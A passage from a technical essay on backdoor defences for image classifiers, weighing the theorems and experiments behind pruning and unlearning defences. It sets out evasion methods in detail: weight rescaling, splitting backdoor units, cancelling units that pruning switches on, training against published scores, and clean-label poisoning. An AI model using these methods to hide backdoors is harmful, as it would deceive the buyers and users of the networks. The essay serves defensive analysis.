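where s is the learned number that decides how far the two masks share the channel. The proof takes a few lines. Write g for g(k(a − ½)). Since g(−z) = 1 − g(z), the mask entry is g + s(1 − g) and the inverse entry is (1 − g) + s·g. These add up to exactly 1 + s, so the true gap is s, half of what the lemma allows. For a channel with a = 0.9, s = 0.1 and k = 20, the mask entry is about 1.0 and the inverse entry about 0.1.

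The lemma holds for any values of a and s, including random ones, and for a network with no backdoor. It contains no image, weight or trigger, so it doesn't belong to any of the three links.

Dunnett and colleagues go no further because applying masks to convolutional networks makes the problem non-convex, which they say rules out the kind of analysis that some fine-tuning papers offer. A convex function curves upwards everywhere, so a step-by-step search cannot get stuck at a point that is lower than its surroundings but not the lowest overall. Non-convexity is a good reason for not having an optimisation theorem, but a weaker reason for not having a security theorem, which concerns a mask that the defender already has, however she found it.

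Their own tests show that clean accuracy can be a poor guide to security. On a German traffic-sign dataset with 10 clean images per class, they tried eight values between 5 and 100 for λ, the weight of the penalty on s. Against WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, the loss of clean accuracy was 0.0% for all eight values, but the attack success rate varied between 10.1% and 75.8%. Against an attack that hides a different faint pattern in each image, raising λ from 10 to 50 reduced the accuracy loss from 4.0% to 3.1% but increased attack success from 1.0% to 60.7%, so a defender choosing between these two values by clean accuracy would have picked the less secure one.

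### What the theorems for unlearning defences prove

Unlearning defences search for inputs that behave like triggers and retrain the network to ignore them. They adjust all the weights θ rather than only a mask, but their objectives have the same form, and several have accompanying theorems.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, solve

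min over θ of { max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of the average loss on the images xᵢ + δ }

The same change δ is added to every image, like a fixed sticker. When the defender adjusts the weights, the worst δ changes too, and the method of Zeng and colleagues accounts for this when computing the direction of the next adjustment. Their first theorem, on optimisation, bounds the error in that direction after t steps of the search for δ. Part of the error is multiplied by q at each step, where q is the difference between the largest and smallest curvature of the loss divided by their sum. If the curvature lies between 1 and 3, q is ½ and this part halves every time. The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex in δ, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number. The loss of a real network does not satisfy this assumption. Zeng and colleagues themselves criticise ordinary adversarial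 training because its usual justification requires convexity.

Their other two theorems concern generalisation. For a linear model, the probability that a trigger of size up to C fools the model on a new image is at most

(share of the clean images on which it succeeds or nearly succeeds) + 2W(X + C)/√n + 3√(ln(1/p) / 2n)

where W limits the size of the weights and X the size of an image. The bound for attacks that can change each image differently has an extra factor of √d in its middle term, d being the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 that factor is about 55. It drops out here because a single δ shared by all images acts like a few extra parameters of the model. Even so, the bound is weak at the sizes that Zeng and colleagues use. They set C = 10 and test with as few as 100 clean images. If W = 1, the C in the middle term alone contributes 2 · 10/√100 = 2, and a probability is never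 above 1 anyway. In their experiment with 100 images, attack success nevertheless fell from 99.96% to 4.00%, so something other than this theorem explains the result.

The neural network version of the bound also contains the product of all the layers' spectral norms, which can be very large in a deep network. Zeng and colleagues write that the bound tightens as the defender gets more clean images. However, one of its constants, as printed, grows with √n, where n is the number of clean images, and seems to cancel that gain.

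The link to security depends on assuming that the trigger is a single δ of size at most C. If it is, the inner maximum already covers it, and a network with almost no loss under the worst δ resists the trigger on the images where that loss is measured. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a 5 × 5 colour patch changes 75 numbers by at most 1 each, so its size is at most √75 ≈ 8.7, which is within C = 10. A 6 × 6 patch can reach 10.4, and a faint pattern that changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.2 has a size of 11.1. A patch also replaces pixels, whereas δ adds to them, so the change a patch makes differs from image to image. Wei and colleagues similarly object that the method has no guarantee against triggers that vary with the image or do more than add a pattern.

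### A real security theorem and its condition

Wei and colleagues allow a different change for each image. Let S be a set of permitted changes, for example all those that alter no pixel by more than 0.2. Define the adversarial risk of a network as the share of images that some change in S causes it to misclassify. Their first proposition is that, if the change the trigger makes to each image lies in S,

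attack success rate ≤ adversarial risk

The trigger is one of the changes in S, so if the triggered image fools the network, at least one change in S fools it. This security theorem needs no convexity and no assumption about how the attacker inserted the backdoor. It applies to any classifier, including a pruned network. As stated, it covers only the clean images the defender has, and extending it to new images would also require a generalisation theorem.

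Adversarial risk is usually far higher than attack success, and forcing it down reduces accuracy. Wei and colleagues therefore look for a tighter bound. If the trigger worked on an image before the repair and still works after it, both networks must give the triggered image the same wrong label. So, for images on which the trigger originally worked, they count only the changes that make both networks give the same wrong label. The resulting risk lies between attack success and adversarial risk. For instance, the trigger might fool the repaired network on 3 images out of 100, shared errors might be possible on 10, and errors of any kind on 40. Targeting this smaller risk also helps in practice. On Tiny ImageNet, against a faint blended pattern, ordinary adversarial training left an accuracy of 46.39% and an attack success rate of 38.03%, while their method left an accuracy of 51.47% and an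 attack success rate of 0.02%.

The algorithm minimises a slightly different quantity from this bound, because the defender does not know on which images the trigger originally worked. Wei and colleagues treat it as having worked on all of them, and prove that this makes a difference of at most 1 minus the original attack success rate. That is at most 5 points if the backdoor works 95% of the time, but up to 40 points if a supplier accepts one that works 60% of the time. Wei and colleagues report that the method still works in such cases. A more serious problem is that they look for the worst change in S with five steps of gradient search, which can miss it. The value the search produces is then too low to be an upper bound.

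The theorem also depends on the trigger being in S, which excludes triggers that change any pixel by more than 0.2. The defence worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10, where the largest pixel change averaged 0.172, but failed on Tiny ImageNet, where it averaged 0.348. Wei and colleagues name this as an important weakness. The defence can still work when the trigger is outside S. A white square changes any pixel darker than 0.8 by more than 0.2, but the defence reduced the success rate of the white-square attack on CIFAR-10 from 95.03% to 1.53%. The theorem doesn't cover the failure on Tiny ImageNet or the success against the white square, so the latter is only an empirical result.

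Making S larger doesn't solve the problem. Dunnett and colleagues, who modelled their search for triggers on this method, allow each pixel to change by up to 1. That covers every trigger that keeps the image size the same, but it also covers changing a photograph of a stop sign into one of a warning sign. An accurate network must change its answer when this happens, so its adversarial risk is close to 100%. The shared risk is no better, because the definition counts it as a shared error when both networks correctly recognise the warning sign. A useful S must contain the attacker's trigger and exclude real changes of class, and the defender must choose it without knowing the trigger.

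Another approach is to prove the regularity itself. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) contains a theorem that the loss of a backdoored network is less smooth than that of a clean one, meaning that its gradient can change faster as the weights change. If every backdoor made the loss rougher than some known threshold, any network smoother than that threshold would be free of backdoors. But the proof assumes that the attacker made the network memorise the trigger, and that small changes to the weights destroy what it memorised. These assumptions may describe ordinary data poisoning well, but a supplier who sets the weights directly need not satisfy them. The theorem also measures smoothness on data that includes correctly labelled triggered images, which the defender does not have.

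### The same function with different weights

Scores based on weights or activations have a further problem, which a small example makes clear. The network here is made up and comes from none of the papers above. It has one hidden layer of four units, and its score for each label is

v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + v₃h₃ + v₄h₄, where hⱼ = max(0, wⱼ·x + bⱼ)

Here wⱼ and bⱼ are the incoming weights and bias of unit j, and vⱼ is its outgoing weight to that label. The first three units are used for ordinary traffic-sign recognition. The fourth responds to the yellow square and raises the score for "speed limit".

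| Unit | Role | Average clean activation, original weights | Average clean activation, rescaled weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | Backdoor | 0.1 | 3.0 |

Fine-Pruning removes the least active unit first. With the original weights this is unit 4, so one step removes the backdoor. But suppose the supplier multiplies w₄ and b₄ by 30 and divides all the outgoing weights of unit 4 by 30 before handing over the network. For any positive number c, max(0, c·z) = c · max(0, z), so h₄ becomes 30 times larger on every input, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. The network's output is unchanged for every image, with or without a yellow square. Unit 3 is now the least active, so the rule deletes a clean unit first. If accuracy drops too far, the defender stops there with the backdoor intact. If she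 continues, the rule removes units 2 and 1 before it reaches unit 4.

The supplier needs no data or training for this. In a network with batch normalisation, the same change to the rescaling parameters has the same effect.

Other scores are just as easy to change. The score that Zheng and colleagues use depends on the size of a channel's incoming weights, so the supplier would rescale in the opposite direction. If the cut-off is 1.6 and the backdoor channel has a norm of 2.4, dividing its incoming weights and bias by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 3 reduces the norm to 0.8. The supplier could even give every channel in a layer a norm of exactly 1, so that the standard deviation is 0, no channel is above the cut-off and the rule removes nothing. This moves the excess into the next layer, but the supplier can repeat the step until the excess reaches the final layer, at least in a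 network without skip connections. Filter size has the same weakness. So does the trigger-activated change, which would also be 30 times larger for unit 4 after the first rescaling, even though it is computed with the real trigger.

Some scores are unchanged by rescaling. The product of a unit's incoming and outgoing weight norms stays the same, because one grows by the factor that shrinks the other. Adversarial Neuron Pruning is also unaffected, because it perturbs weights and biases in proportion to their size. Against such scores, the supplier can split the backdoor unit, replacing unit 4 with 20 copies that each have the same incoming weights and bias but one twentieth of the outgoing weights. The copies' outputs add up to unit 4's original contribution for every input, so the function is again identical. If the product score of unit 4 was 6 and the clean units scored 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0,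 each copy now scores 0.3, and a rule that removes the highest-scoring units starts with the clean ones.

Splitting also makes partial removal less useful. Suppose the original unit added 10 points to "speed limit" when the square was present, and "stop" was otherwise ahead by 4.2. Each of the 20 copies adds 0.5, so the defender has to remove 12 of them before the attack fails. In Adversarial Neuron Pruning, each copy's mask entry receives only a twentieth of the original push. If the original entry would have fallen from 1 to 0.1, each copy's entry falls to roughly 0.955 in the same number of steps, well above the threshold of 0.4 that Wei and colleagues used for this method. Running the algorithm for longer might still remove the copies, because together they matter as much as the single unit did.

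Before computing the scores, a defender who expects these tricks can undo them by rescaling every unit to the same incoming norm and merging units whose incoming weights point in the same direction. The supplier can respond by making the copies slightly different, which barely changes the function but prevents an exact merge. The defender would also still need a theorem that connects the standardised score to attack success.

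A unit's score depends on which weights the supplier used to represent the function, and infinitely many sets of weights represent the same function. Whether the network has a backdoor depends only on its outputs for each input. The adversarial risk that Wei and colleagues use is also defined only by inputs and outputs, so neither rescaling nor splitting changes it. This is why they could prove a security theorem about it, though the approach requires choosing S and finding the true worst case within it.

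## What happens when the attacker knows the rule

A supplier can rescale or split a unit after training has finished. A supplier who also runs the training can go further and train the network to have a harmless-looking score. Ordinary backdoor training looks for weights θ that make two losses small, one on clean images and one on triggered images with the attacker's label. Once a defender has published a pruning rule, the attacker can add a third term and minimise

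L_clean(θ) + L_trigger(θ) + μ · s(θ)

where s(θ) measures how far the backdoor units stand out under the published score and μ sets the weight of that term.

Suppose the buyer rejects any network with clean accuracy below c. What she needs to know about a defence D is its worst case:

W(D) = the highest attack success rate after D, over all networks with clean accuracy of at least c

Each experiment measures the attack success rate after D for one network, so it gives only a lower bound on W(D). Even after a hundred successful repairs, W(D) could still be 100%. W(D) is low only if an attacker who evades the score must lose attack success or clean accuracy. Adaptive attacks give an idea of how large that loss has to be.

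### Fine-Pruning and its own counter-attack

Liu and colleagues attacked their own rule in the paper that introduced it. The rule removes units that are inactive on clean images, so they trained networks in which the backdoor and the ordinary task use the same units. The other units in the layer were decoys, inactive on both clean and backdoored inputs. About 84% of the units in the last convolutional layer were inactive in the face recognition network, and 85% to 97% were inactive in the speech and traffic-sign networks.

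Pruning then removed the decoys first. In face recognition, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the attack success rate dropped. In speech recognition, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. In traffic sign recognition, the attack success rate stayed high even as accuracy fell.

Hiding the backdoor had little effect on clean accuracy or attack success in two of the three cases. Clean accuracy fell from 97.8% to 97.4% for faces and from 99.0% to 98.8% for speech, and the attack success rate before any defence changed by at most one percentage point. For traffic signs, accuracy fell by about 3 points and attack success by about 9.

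Liu and colleagues included fine-tuning in their final method because of this attack. If the backdoor shares units with the ordinary task, clean images activate those units, and further training changes their weights. After pruning followed by fine-tuning, the pruning-aware attack succeeded 0% of the time for faces, 0% for speech and 37% for traffic signs. They present the speech results as a game in which the defender's payoff is clean accuracy minus attack success rate.

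| Defender's choice | Ordinary backdoor | Pruning-aware backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.555 | 0.468 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.968 | 0.986 |

The defender does better with the combination against either attack. But this game gives the attacker only two options, and the combination could do much worse against a third. Liu and colleagues explain that this would happen if the attacker found starting weights from which training on clean data settles nearby with the backdoor still in place. They say they cannot guarantee that no such weights exist.

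*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed to survive fine-tuning. After planting the backdoor, the attacker simulates the defence by training on clean images while penalising changes that would make the network forget the backdoor. The method also favours flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. When the defender then fine-tunes the network, the gradients are small, so the weights hardly move.

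On CIFAR-10 with a small patch as the trigger, four kinds of fine-tuning reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 99.6% to between 1.2% and 14.1%. The rehearsed backdoor's success rate stayed at 100% against all four, and its clean accuracy was half a percentage point higher than the ordinary one's. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet it was less durable, but its success rate was still between 74% and 99.8%. Pham and colleagues did not combine fine-tuning with pruning, which could still remove a rehearsed backdoor if it is in silent units. Their results undermine the assumption behind the reply to the pruning-aware attack, that clean training will overwrite a backdoor that shares units with the ordinary task.

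### Training against the score

A score based on how differently a unit responds with and without the trigger might be one that the attacker cannot avoid. Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tested a rule of this kind from Neural Cleanse, a defence that reconstructs a trigger from the network and then removes the units whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered images. They applied the rule using the true trigger, which is better information than any real defender would have.

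The rule worked against an ordinary backdoor in a network for German traffic signs, though it lowered accuracy by about 8%. Tan and Shokri then retrained the network so that the backdoor units responded 100,000 times more weakly but their signals had the same effect on the output. The rule now removed ordinary units first. Accuracy collapsed, and the attack success rate rose because the backdoor's signal was stronger relative to what was left. The retraining used optimisation to achieve the same effect as the arithmetic rescaling of unit 4.

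That attack targets one particular score. Tan and Shokri also built a more general attack using a discriminator, a second network that tries to tell from the hidden activations whether an image contains the trigger. They trained the backdoored network to make the discriminator fail. If the discriminator does no better than chance, clean and triggered images produce nearly the same activations, so a score that compares them gives little information about what to prune. On CIFAR-10, pruning eliminated this backdoor only once accuracy had fallen to 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

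Pruning was harder to evade than the other defences Tan and Shokri attacked. Thirty passes through the training data were enough to evade two defences that filter the data, but evading pruning took 1,000. But the pruning rule had already failed against the ordinary backdoor in two of the four combinations of network and dataset, and Tan and Shokri left those two out of the comparison.

The other pruning rules in the earlier table of methods all came after Fine-Pruning. In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas (2025) tested four of them against 12 published attacks. Most of these attacks hide the trigger in the image or in the network's internal features, without regard to the weights. Pruning can work well against such attacks, and Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced the success rate of eight of the 12 to below 10%.

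Xu and Koffas then designed their own attack, Grond, which uses a pruning rule during training. After each pass through the data, they compute a version of Zheng and colleagues' Lipschitz score and overwrite the weights of channels with outlying scores with the layer's average. The network has to relearn the backdoor in a less conspicuous form each time, until it is spread over many channels. The table shows attack success rates in per cent on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned unless otherwise noted.

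| Attack | No defence | Fine-Pruning | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Lipschitz pruning | Reconstructive pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 100 | 71.7 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 13.8 |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 99.4 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| DFBA (one neuron per layer, written into the weights) | 100 | 0.0 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 0.9 |
| Narcissus (poisoned images keep their labels) | 99.6 | 96.5 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 94.6 |
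| Grond | 98.0 | 99.7 | 94.0 | 87.9 | 85.2 |
| Grond, 0.5% poisoned | 92.9 | 91.0 | 84.0 | 86.8 | 84.6 |

Grond trains against one score and evades four, probably because all four respond to much the same thing, a small group of conspicuous units. A defender who combines them therefore probably gains less than she might expect. As noted earlier, suppliers who edit weights directly can evade defences built for poisoning, but the DFBA row shows that this control helps when they use it to hide the backdoor from the score. DFBA edits the weights, but it puts the whole backdoor in one neuron per layer and is among the easiest attacks to prune.

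Fine-tuning with FT-SAM reduced Grond's success rate to 80% on CIFAR-10 and 72% on German traffic signs. Grond's trigger is a faint pattern that Xu and Koffas compute on a separate, clean network to push images towards the attacker's class. Such a pattern can fool other clean networks to some extent, so part of the success that remains after pruning may not come from a backdoor, and no pruning rule could remove that part.

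### An attacker who can only supply data

All of these attackers control the training. An attacker who can only add images to a public dataset cannot add a term to the loss, and has to influence the score through the data. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such an attacker can break a commonly observed pattern, in which the poisoned and clean images of the attacker's class form two separate clusters in the last hidden layer. Defences that rely on this pattern delete the suspicious cluster from the training data and train again. They do not prune, but like the pruning scores, they need the trigger to leave a distinct mark inside the network.

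The attack adds 150 triggered images with the attacker's label to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, along with more triggered images that keep their correct labels. The correct labels prevent the network from relying on the trigger alone, so it has to combine the trigger with ordinary image features. The triggers in the training data are also weaker and more varied than the one the attacker uses later.

The strongest of the four defences, SPECTRE, removed at least 96% of the poisoned images from six earlier attacks and left those attacks with success rates of at most 7.7%. It removed none of the poisoned images from the patch version of the new attack, which kept a success rate of 94.8%. For the version that blends a faint picture into each image, Qi and colleagues varied the number of correctly labelled triggered images, which shows what the attacker gives up to avoid detection.

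| Correctly labelled triggered images | Attack success, no defence | Poisoned images removed by SPECTRE | Attack success after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

The attacker does best with 200 such images and then succeeds 78.2% of the time, compared with 89.0% without a defence, so SPECTRE lowers the success rate by about 11 points. The attack also has to stay small, because with 1,000 poisoned images the network learns a strong trigger signal again and the defences start to work. Qi and colleagues leave open whether a data poisoner could make the two kinds of image completely indistinguishable, as attackers who control training have done.

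A rule can also fail against an attacker who has not targeted it, if its score ignores the part of the input that carries the trigger. *Temporal Poisoning* (Riaño, Picek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with spiking neural networks, whose units send pulses over time. The networks' inputs come from cameras that record changes in brightness as a stream of separate events. The trigger alters only the timing of the events, for instance by compressing them all into one short burst, and the poisoned recordings keep their correct labels.

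Let R(x) be the picture made by summing all events in a recording x over time, and let φ(x) be the recording with the trigger. The trigger neither adds nor moves events, so R(φ(x)) = R(x). A score that depends only on R therefore gives the same value with and without the trigger, and tuning the threshold cannot help. Riaño and colleagues' adaptation of Fine-Pruning also averages over time, so a unit that fires in one burst gets the same score as one that fires steadily, if their totals match.

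With 59 poisoned recordings, less than 0.1% of the training set, the burst trigger succeeded every time on an event-camera version of a handwritten-digit dataset. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2 points on the digits. On a dataset of gestures, however, one network's accuracy fell from 93% to 70%, which a buyer would notice. A simple detector that measures how events are distributed over the 16 time steps caught the tested triggers, so a defender who knows to check that distribution can counter the attack. An attacker who knows about the detector would look for a trigger that it misses.

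### A proof about the wrong quantity

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server combines the updates they send back. Unlike the buyer of a finished network, the server can compare each update with those of honest participants. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who knows the server's method, its settings and every honest update. They designed attacks against 13 defences and ran seven of them on CIFAR-10 with 20 participants.

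All seven defences tested failed. One malicious participant was enough to break three of them, two were enough for another three, and the last took four. With eight malicious participants, every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time, while clean accuracy stayed close to that of the undefended model. The researchers did not test six other defences, including one that combines fine-tuning with pruning. They expect that one to fail because they had already broken fine-tuning alone, and they think pruning has the same weakness against strongly embedded backdoors.

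One of the seven, median-of-means, provably limits how much any single update can change the result. It splits the updates into random groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages separately for each weight. Fenaux and colleagues attacked it without contradicting the proof, by pushing the median slightly in the same direction for every weight so that the small shifts add up. In a network with 11 million weights, a shift of 0.001 in each moves the network by 0.001 · √11,000,000 ≈ 3.3, which can be enough to carry a backdoor. The theorem does not guarantee security because it bounds the influence on each weight, not the effect on the network's answers.

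### Pruning can switch a backdoor on

In the cases so far, pruning has at worst left the backdoor in place, but it can also create a working backdoor in a network that had none. In the rescaled four-unit traffic-sign network, the backdoor unit has an average clean activation of 3.0 and adds 10 points to "speed limit" when the yellow square is present. Suppose the supplier adds a fifth unit with the backdoor unit's original, small weights but with outgoing weights of the opposite sign.

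| Unit | Role | Average clean activation | Effect of the square on "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Ordinary | 1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | Ordinary | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | Backdoor | 3.0 | +10 |
| 5 | Canceller | 0.1 | −10 |

Units 4 and 5 cancel exactly on every input, so the network gives the same answers as one with only the three ordinary units. It reads a stickered stop sign correctly, and no test of its inputs and outputs can find the backdoor, because it is inactive. Fine-Pruning then removes unit 5, the least active unit. The square now adds 10 points to "speed limit", more than the 4.2-point lead "stop" had, so pruning has activated the backdoor. The defender would have to prune all the ordinary units before further pruning could remove it.

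Rounding weights to save memory can have the same effect. Suppose the backdoor reaches the output through one weight of 10, and 25 other units with a weight of −0.4 each cancel it. Rounding to whole numbers keeps the 10 but turns every −0.4 into 0. Pruning a network with n units could produce any of 2ⁿ networks, and the supplier may have prepared the one that the published rule selects. A defender who searches for triggers should therefore search after pruning, on the network she intends to use.

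Real networks show milder versions of this effect even when nobody plans it. In one of Xu and Koffas's tests on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, Lipschitz pruning raised the success rate of the Narcissus attack from 81.3% to 86.4%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points.

A backdoor can also return after a repair that seemed to work. In the version of the traffic-sign network with 20 copies of the backdoor unit, each copy adds 0.5 points. After the defender removes 12 of them, the remaining eight add 4.0 points, less than the 4.2 the attack needs, so the measured attack success rate is zero. But if a slightly larger square makes each copy respond 10% more strongly, the eight add 4.4 points and the attack works again.

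An attack success rate therefore describes a network together with one particular trigger. The attacker can change the trigger after the repair, and invertible masks brought no gain against this. Qi and colleagues' attack depends on using a stronger trigger at attack time than the one in the training data. When they used the same blended trigger in training and in the attack, the success rate without any defence was 52.1% instead of 76.5%.

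### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a defence has passed n tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is below 5% when p is greater than about 3/n, since −ln 0.05 ≈ 3. So with 95% confidence, the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Dunnett and colleagues used 288 settings, and a defence that passed in all of them would have a failure rate of at most about 1%, with the same confidence.

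The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that future attacks come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The 288 settings contain only eight different attacks, so n is closer to 8 if we want to predict how the defence will do against a new attack. The exact bound for n = 8 is 31%.

An attacker who knows the defence chooses a backdoor that defeats it instead of drawing one at random. Suppose one possible backdoor in 10,000 defeats the defence. A test of 288 random backdoors would then find no failure 97% of the time, but the defence would fail every time against this attacker.

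The distribution can also change without an adaptive attacker. In the study of never-poisoned twins, Xu and colleagues ran fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning and a third standard method on 11 networks with a fixed-patch backdoor. All 33 repairs brought the attack success rate to 5% or less. If the repairs are treated as independent, the rule above gives a failure rate of at most about 9%. But when the backdoored networks were trained without ever lowering the learning rate, only 15 of 33 repairs succeeded. With the normal schedule, the same three methods succeeded in only 1 of 69 cases against four other published attacks.

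Most published records are weaker than this one because the tests are easier. Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of the 183 defences they reviewed had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. Few papers included clean-label attacks. Abad and colleagues count an adaptive attacker in more than half of the papers, but in their introduction they describe tests against attackers who know the defence as almost absent. Many of the adaptive attackers they counted were therefore probably weak.

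In their re-test, Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with five well-known attacks, including Narcissus, which also caused problems for three of the four pruning rules in Xu and Koffas's tests. Other researchers had already published all five attacks, so a defender should expect an attacker who has studied her method to do more damage than even the discouraging ImageNet-1K result suggests, where one defence out of 16 held up.

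### Is a higher price for the attacker worth claiming?

Defenders may not need to stop every attacker if they combine methods so that hiding from one exposes the attacker to another. Fine-Pruning used this idea in 2018, and Fenaux and colleagues have developed it furthest. They describe an attack by a single number δ, the distance between malicious and honest updates. Comparing updates catches attacks with δ above some value δ₁, and fine-tuning removes those with δ below some value δ₂. To escape both, an attack must fall between δ₂ and δ₁, which is impossible if δ₁ ≤ δ₂.

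Three of their combined defences withstood every attack in their tests, including attacks by the participant who knows everything, which is a much stronger test than most defences get. However, the same people designed the defences and the attacks, and the existence of a pair with δ₁ ≤ δ₂ remains a conjecture. Their argument that every attack with a large enough δ gets caught relies on how outlier detection usually behaves, which again has been observed but not proved. The buyer of a single finished network cannot use this defence because she has no honest updates to compare it with.

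The more modest claim that a defence forces attackers to sacrifice performance has the same logical problem as the claim that it stops them. "Evading this defence lowers attack success by at least 10 points" is a claim about every possible attacker, but an experiment measures only one attacker's loss. Qi and colleagues' attack lost 11 points to SPECTRE, which is only an upper limit on the loss an attacker must accept, since a better poisoning method might lose less. In 2018, the pruning-aware face recognition attack lost only 0.4 points of accuracy and 0.2 points of attack success. Cryptographic constructions let some attackers evade any efficient test for the backdoor with essentially no loss.

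The experiments do support a narrower claim about access. Tan and Shokri, Xu and Koffas, and Pham and colleagues all needed control over the training to hide their backdoors without giving up much. The attacker who could only add images gave up more and had to keep the attack small. A defence that stops every attacker except those who run the training is useful to a company that trains its own models on public data, but it does little for someone who buys a finished traffic-sign network, because the supplier ran the training.

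The defender pays a price as well, and she pays it on every network, including the honest ones. Xu and colleagues found that Adversarial Neuron Pruning removed the fixed-patch backdoor from all 11 networks but took about 6.5 points off their accuracy. It took 2.49 points off the practically unpoisoned twins. Suppose one network in 100 has a backdoor. The expected cost of pruning is then

0.99 · 2.49 + 0.01 · 6.5 ≈ 2.5 points

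and the owners of networks without a backdoor bear about 97% of it. These figures still rely on the threshold chosen with the help of the attack success rate. Without that help, the loss on these twins rises to 6.44 points, and the loss on the twins of the WaNet networks rises from 1.78 to 6.79. In Xu and Koffas's tests, the same defence reduced Grond's success rate by 4 points, from 98% to 94%.

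## Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Since 2022, several groups have proved that, for some kinds of network, no score computable in reasonable time can separate backdoored models from clean ones. The adaptive attacks so far each defeat only a few particular rules, which leaves open the possibility of a better score that no attacker can evade. Even before choosing a score, a defender who wants to remove foreign parts of a network needs to know which parts belong there.

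### Triggers and ordinary features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, 2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature. They define a feature as any function that gives each image a 1 or a 0, for instance 1 if the image contains cat ears. A trigger such as a yellow square on a stop sign is therefore a feature, just as the sign's eight corners are, because some function gives 1 to exactly the images that contain it.

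They support the claim with examples, not a theorem. In one example, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet. Every training image still looked plausible and had a correct label, but a network trained on these images leaned towards "cat" when they added a hat to a photograph of something else. In another, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards the class "tennis ball", and earlier work had found that antlers do the same for "deer" on CIFAR-10. A defence that deleted the antler detector as if it were a backdoor would probably make the network worse at recognising deer.

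Every defence therefore has to assume something, and Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions, which are often unstated. Some assume that poisoned and clean images form separate clusters inside the network, which the attack by Qi and colleagues violates. Others assume that the trigger is small or simple, but a trigger such as a hat is neither. Some assume that the poisoned images don't improve accuracy on clean ones, but clean-label attacks can violate this. Certified defences assume that a network can reach good accuracy using only features shared by many training images. But real networks also learn a lot from rare examples, so these defences can only handle a small number of poisoned images without losing much accuracy.

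Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the average output of a network on images with feature φ when exactly k of its training images have that feature. (The output here is the margin, which measures how far the labelled class is ahead of the others.) The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such image:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

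Suppose p training images carry the trigger, and each test network trains on a random share α of the data. The assumption is that, for some δ > 0,

s_trigger(αp) ≥ δ + s_φ(αp) for every other feature φ that p images share

Khaddaj and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that if it is false, the data contain another feature that would make a better trigger, so a defence has no reason to single out the attacker's. They add that a successful backdoor must raise the margin from low to high as k goes from 0 to p, so its strength must be large somewhere in between. This second argument does not show that the strength is large at k = αp, which the assumption requires.

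The guarantee also requires a second assumption, which they can check. It is that a linear formula predicts a network's output on an image from the list of images it trained on, with a mean squared error of at most ε. If

δ > 2pC · √ε · n^(1/4)

for a constant C, where n is the number of training images, then the group of p images with the highest estimated strength is exactly the poisoned set. With n = 50,000 and p = 750, the right-hand side is about 22,000 · C · √ε, so the formula has to be extremely accurate unless C is tiny. Finding the best group is also computationally hard, and the greedy search that they use instead has no guarantee.

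Estimated strength separated poisoned from clean images almost perfectly in seven of eight experiments on CIFAR-10, each with 100,000 trained networks. In the eighth, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the images, and half of those were enough for the network to learn the trigger. Adding more had no effect, so the estimated strength was zero. Khaddaj and colleagues fixed this by training on 30% of the data instead of 50%, but they could see the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. Their full defence, which deletes the highest-scoring images and retrains, restored accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85% in all eight experiments and reduced clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points.

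This guarantee depends on an unusually good condition, because an attacker who violates it risks weakening the attack. But the method needs the training data, which the buyer of a finished traffic-sign network does not have.

### What it means that nobody can tell

Khaddaj and colleagues use "indistinguishable" informally. In cryptography the word has an exact meaning. Let P be the distribution of models that an honest supplier delivers and Q the distribution that a dishonest one delivers. A test A receives one model M and outputs 1 if it flags the model as backdoored. Its advantage is

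| Pr[A(M) = 1 for M from Q] − Pr[A(M) = 1 for M from P] |

A test that flags 40% of backdoored models and 30% of honest ones has an advantage of 0.1. A perfect test has an advantage of 1, and a test that ignores the model has an advantage of 0.

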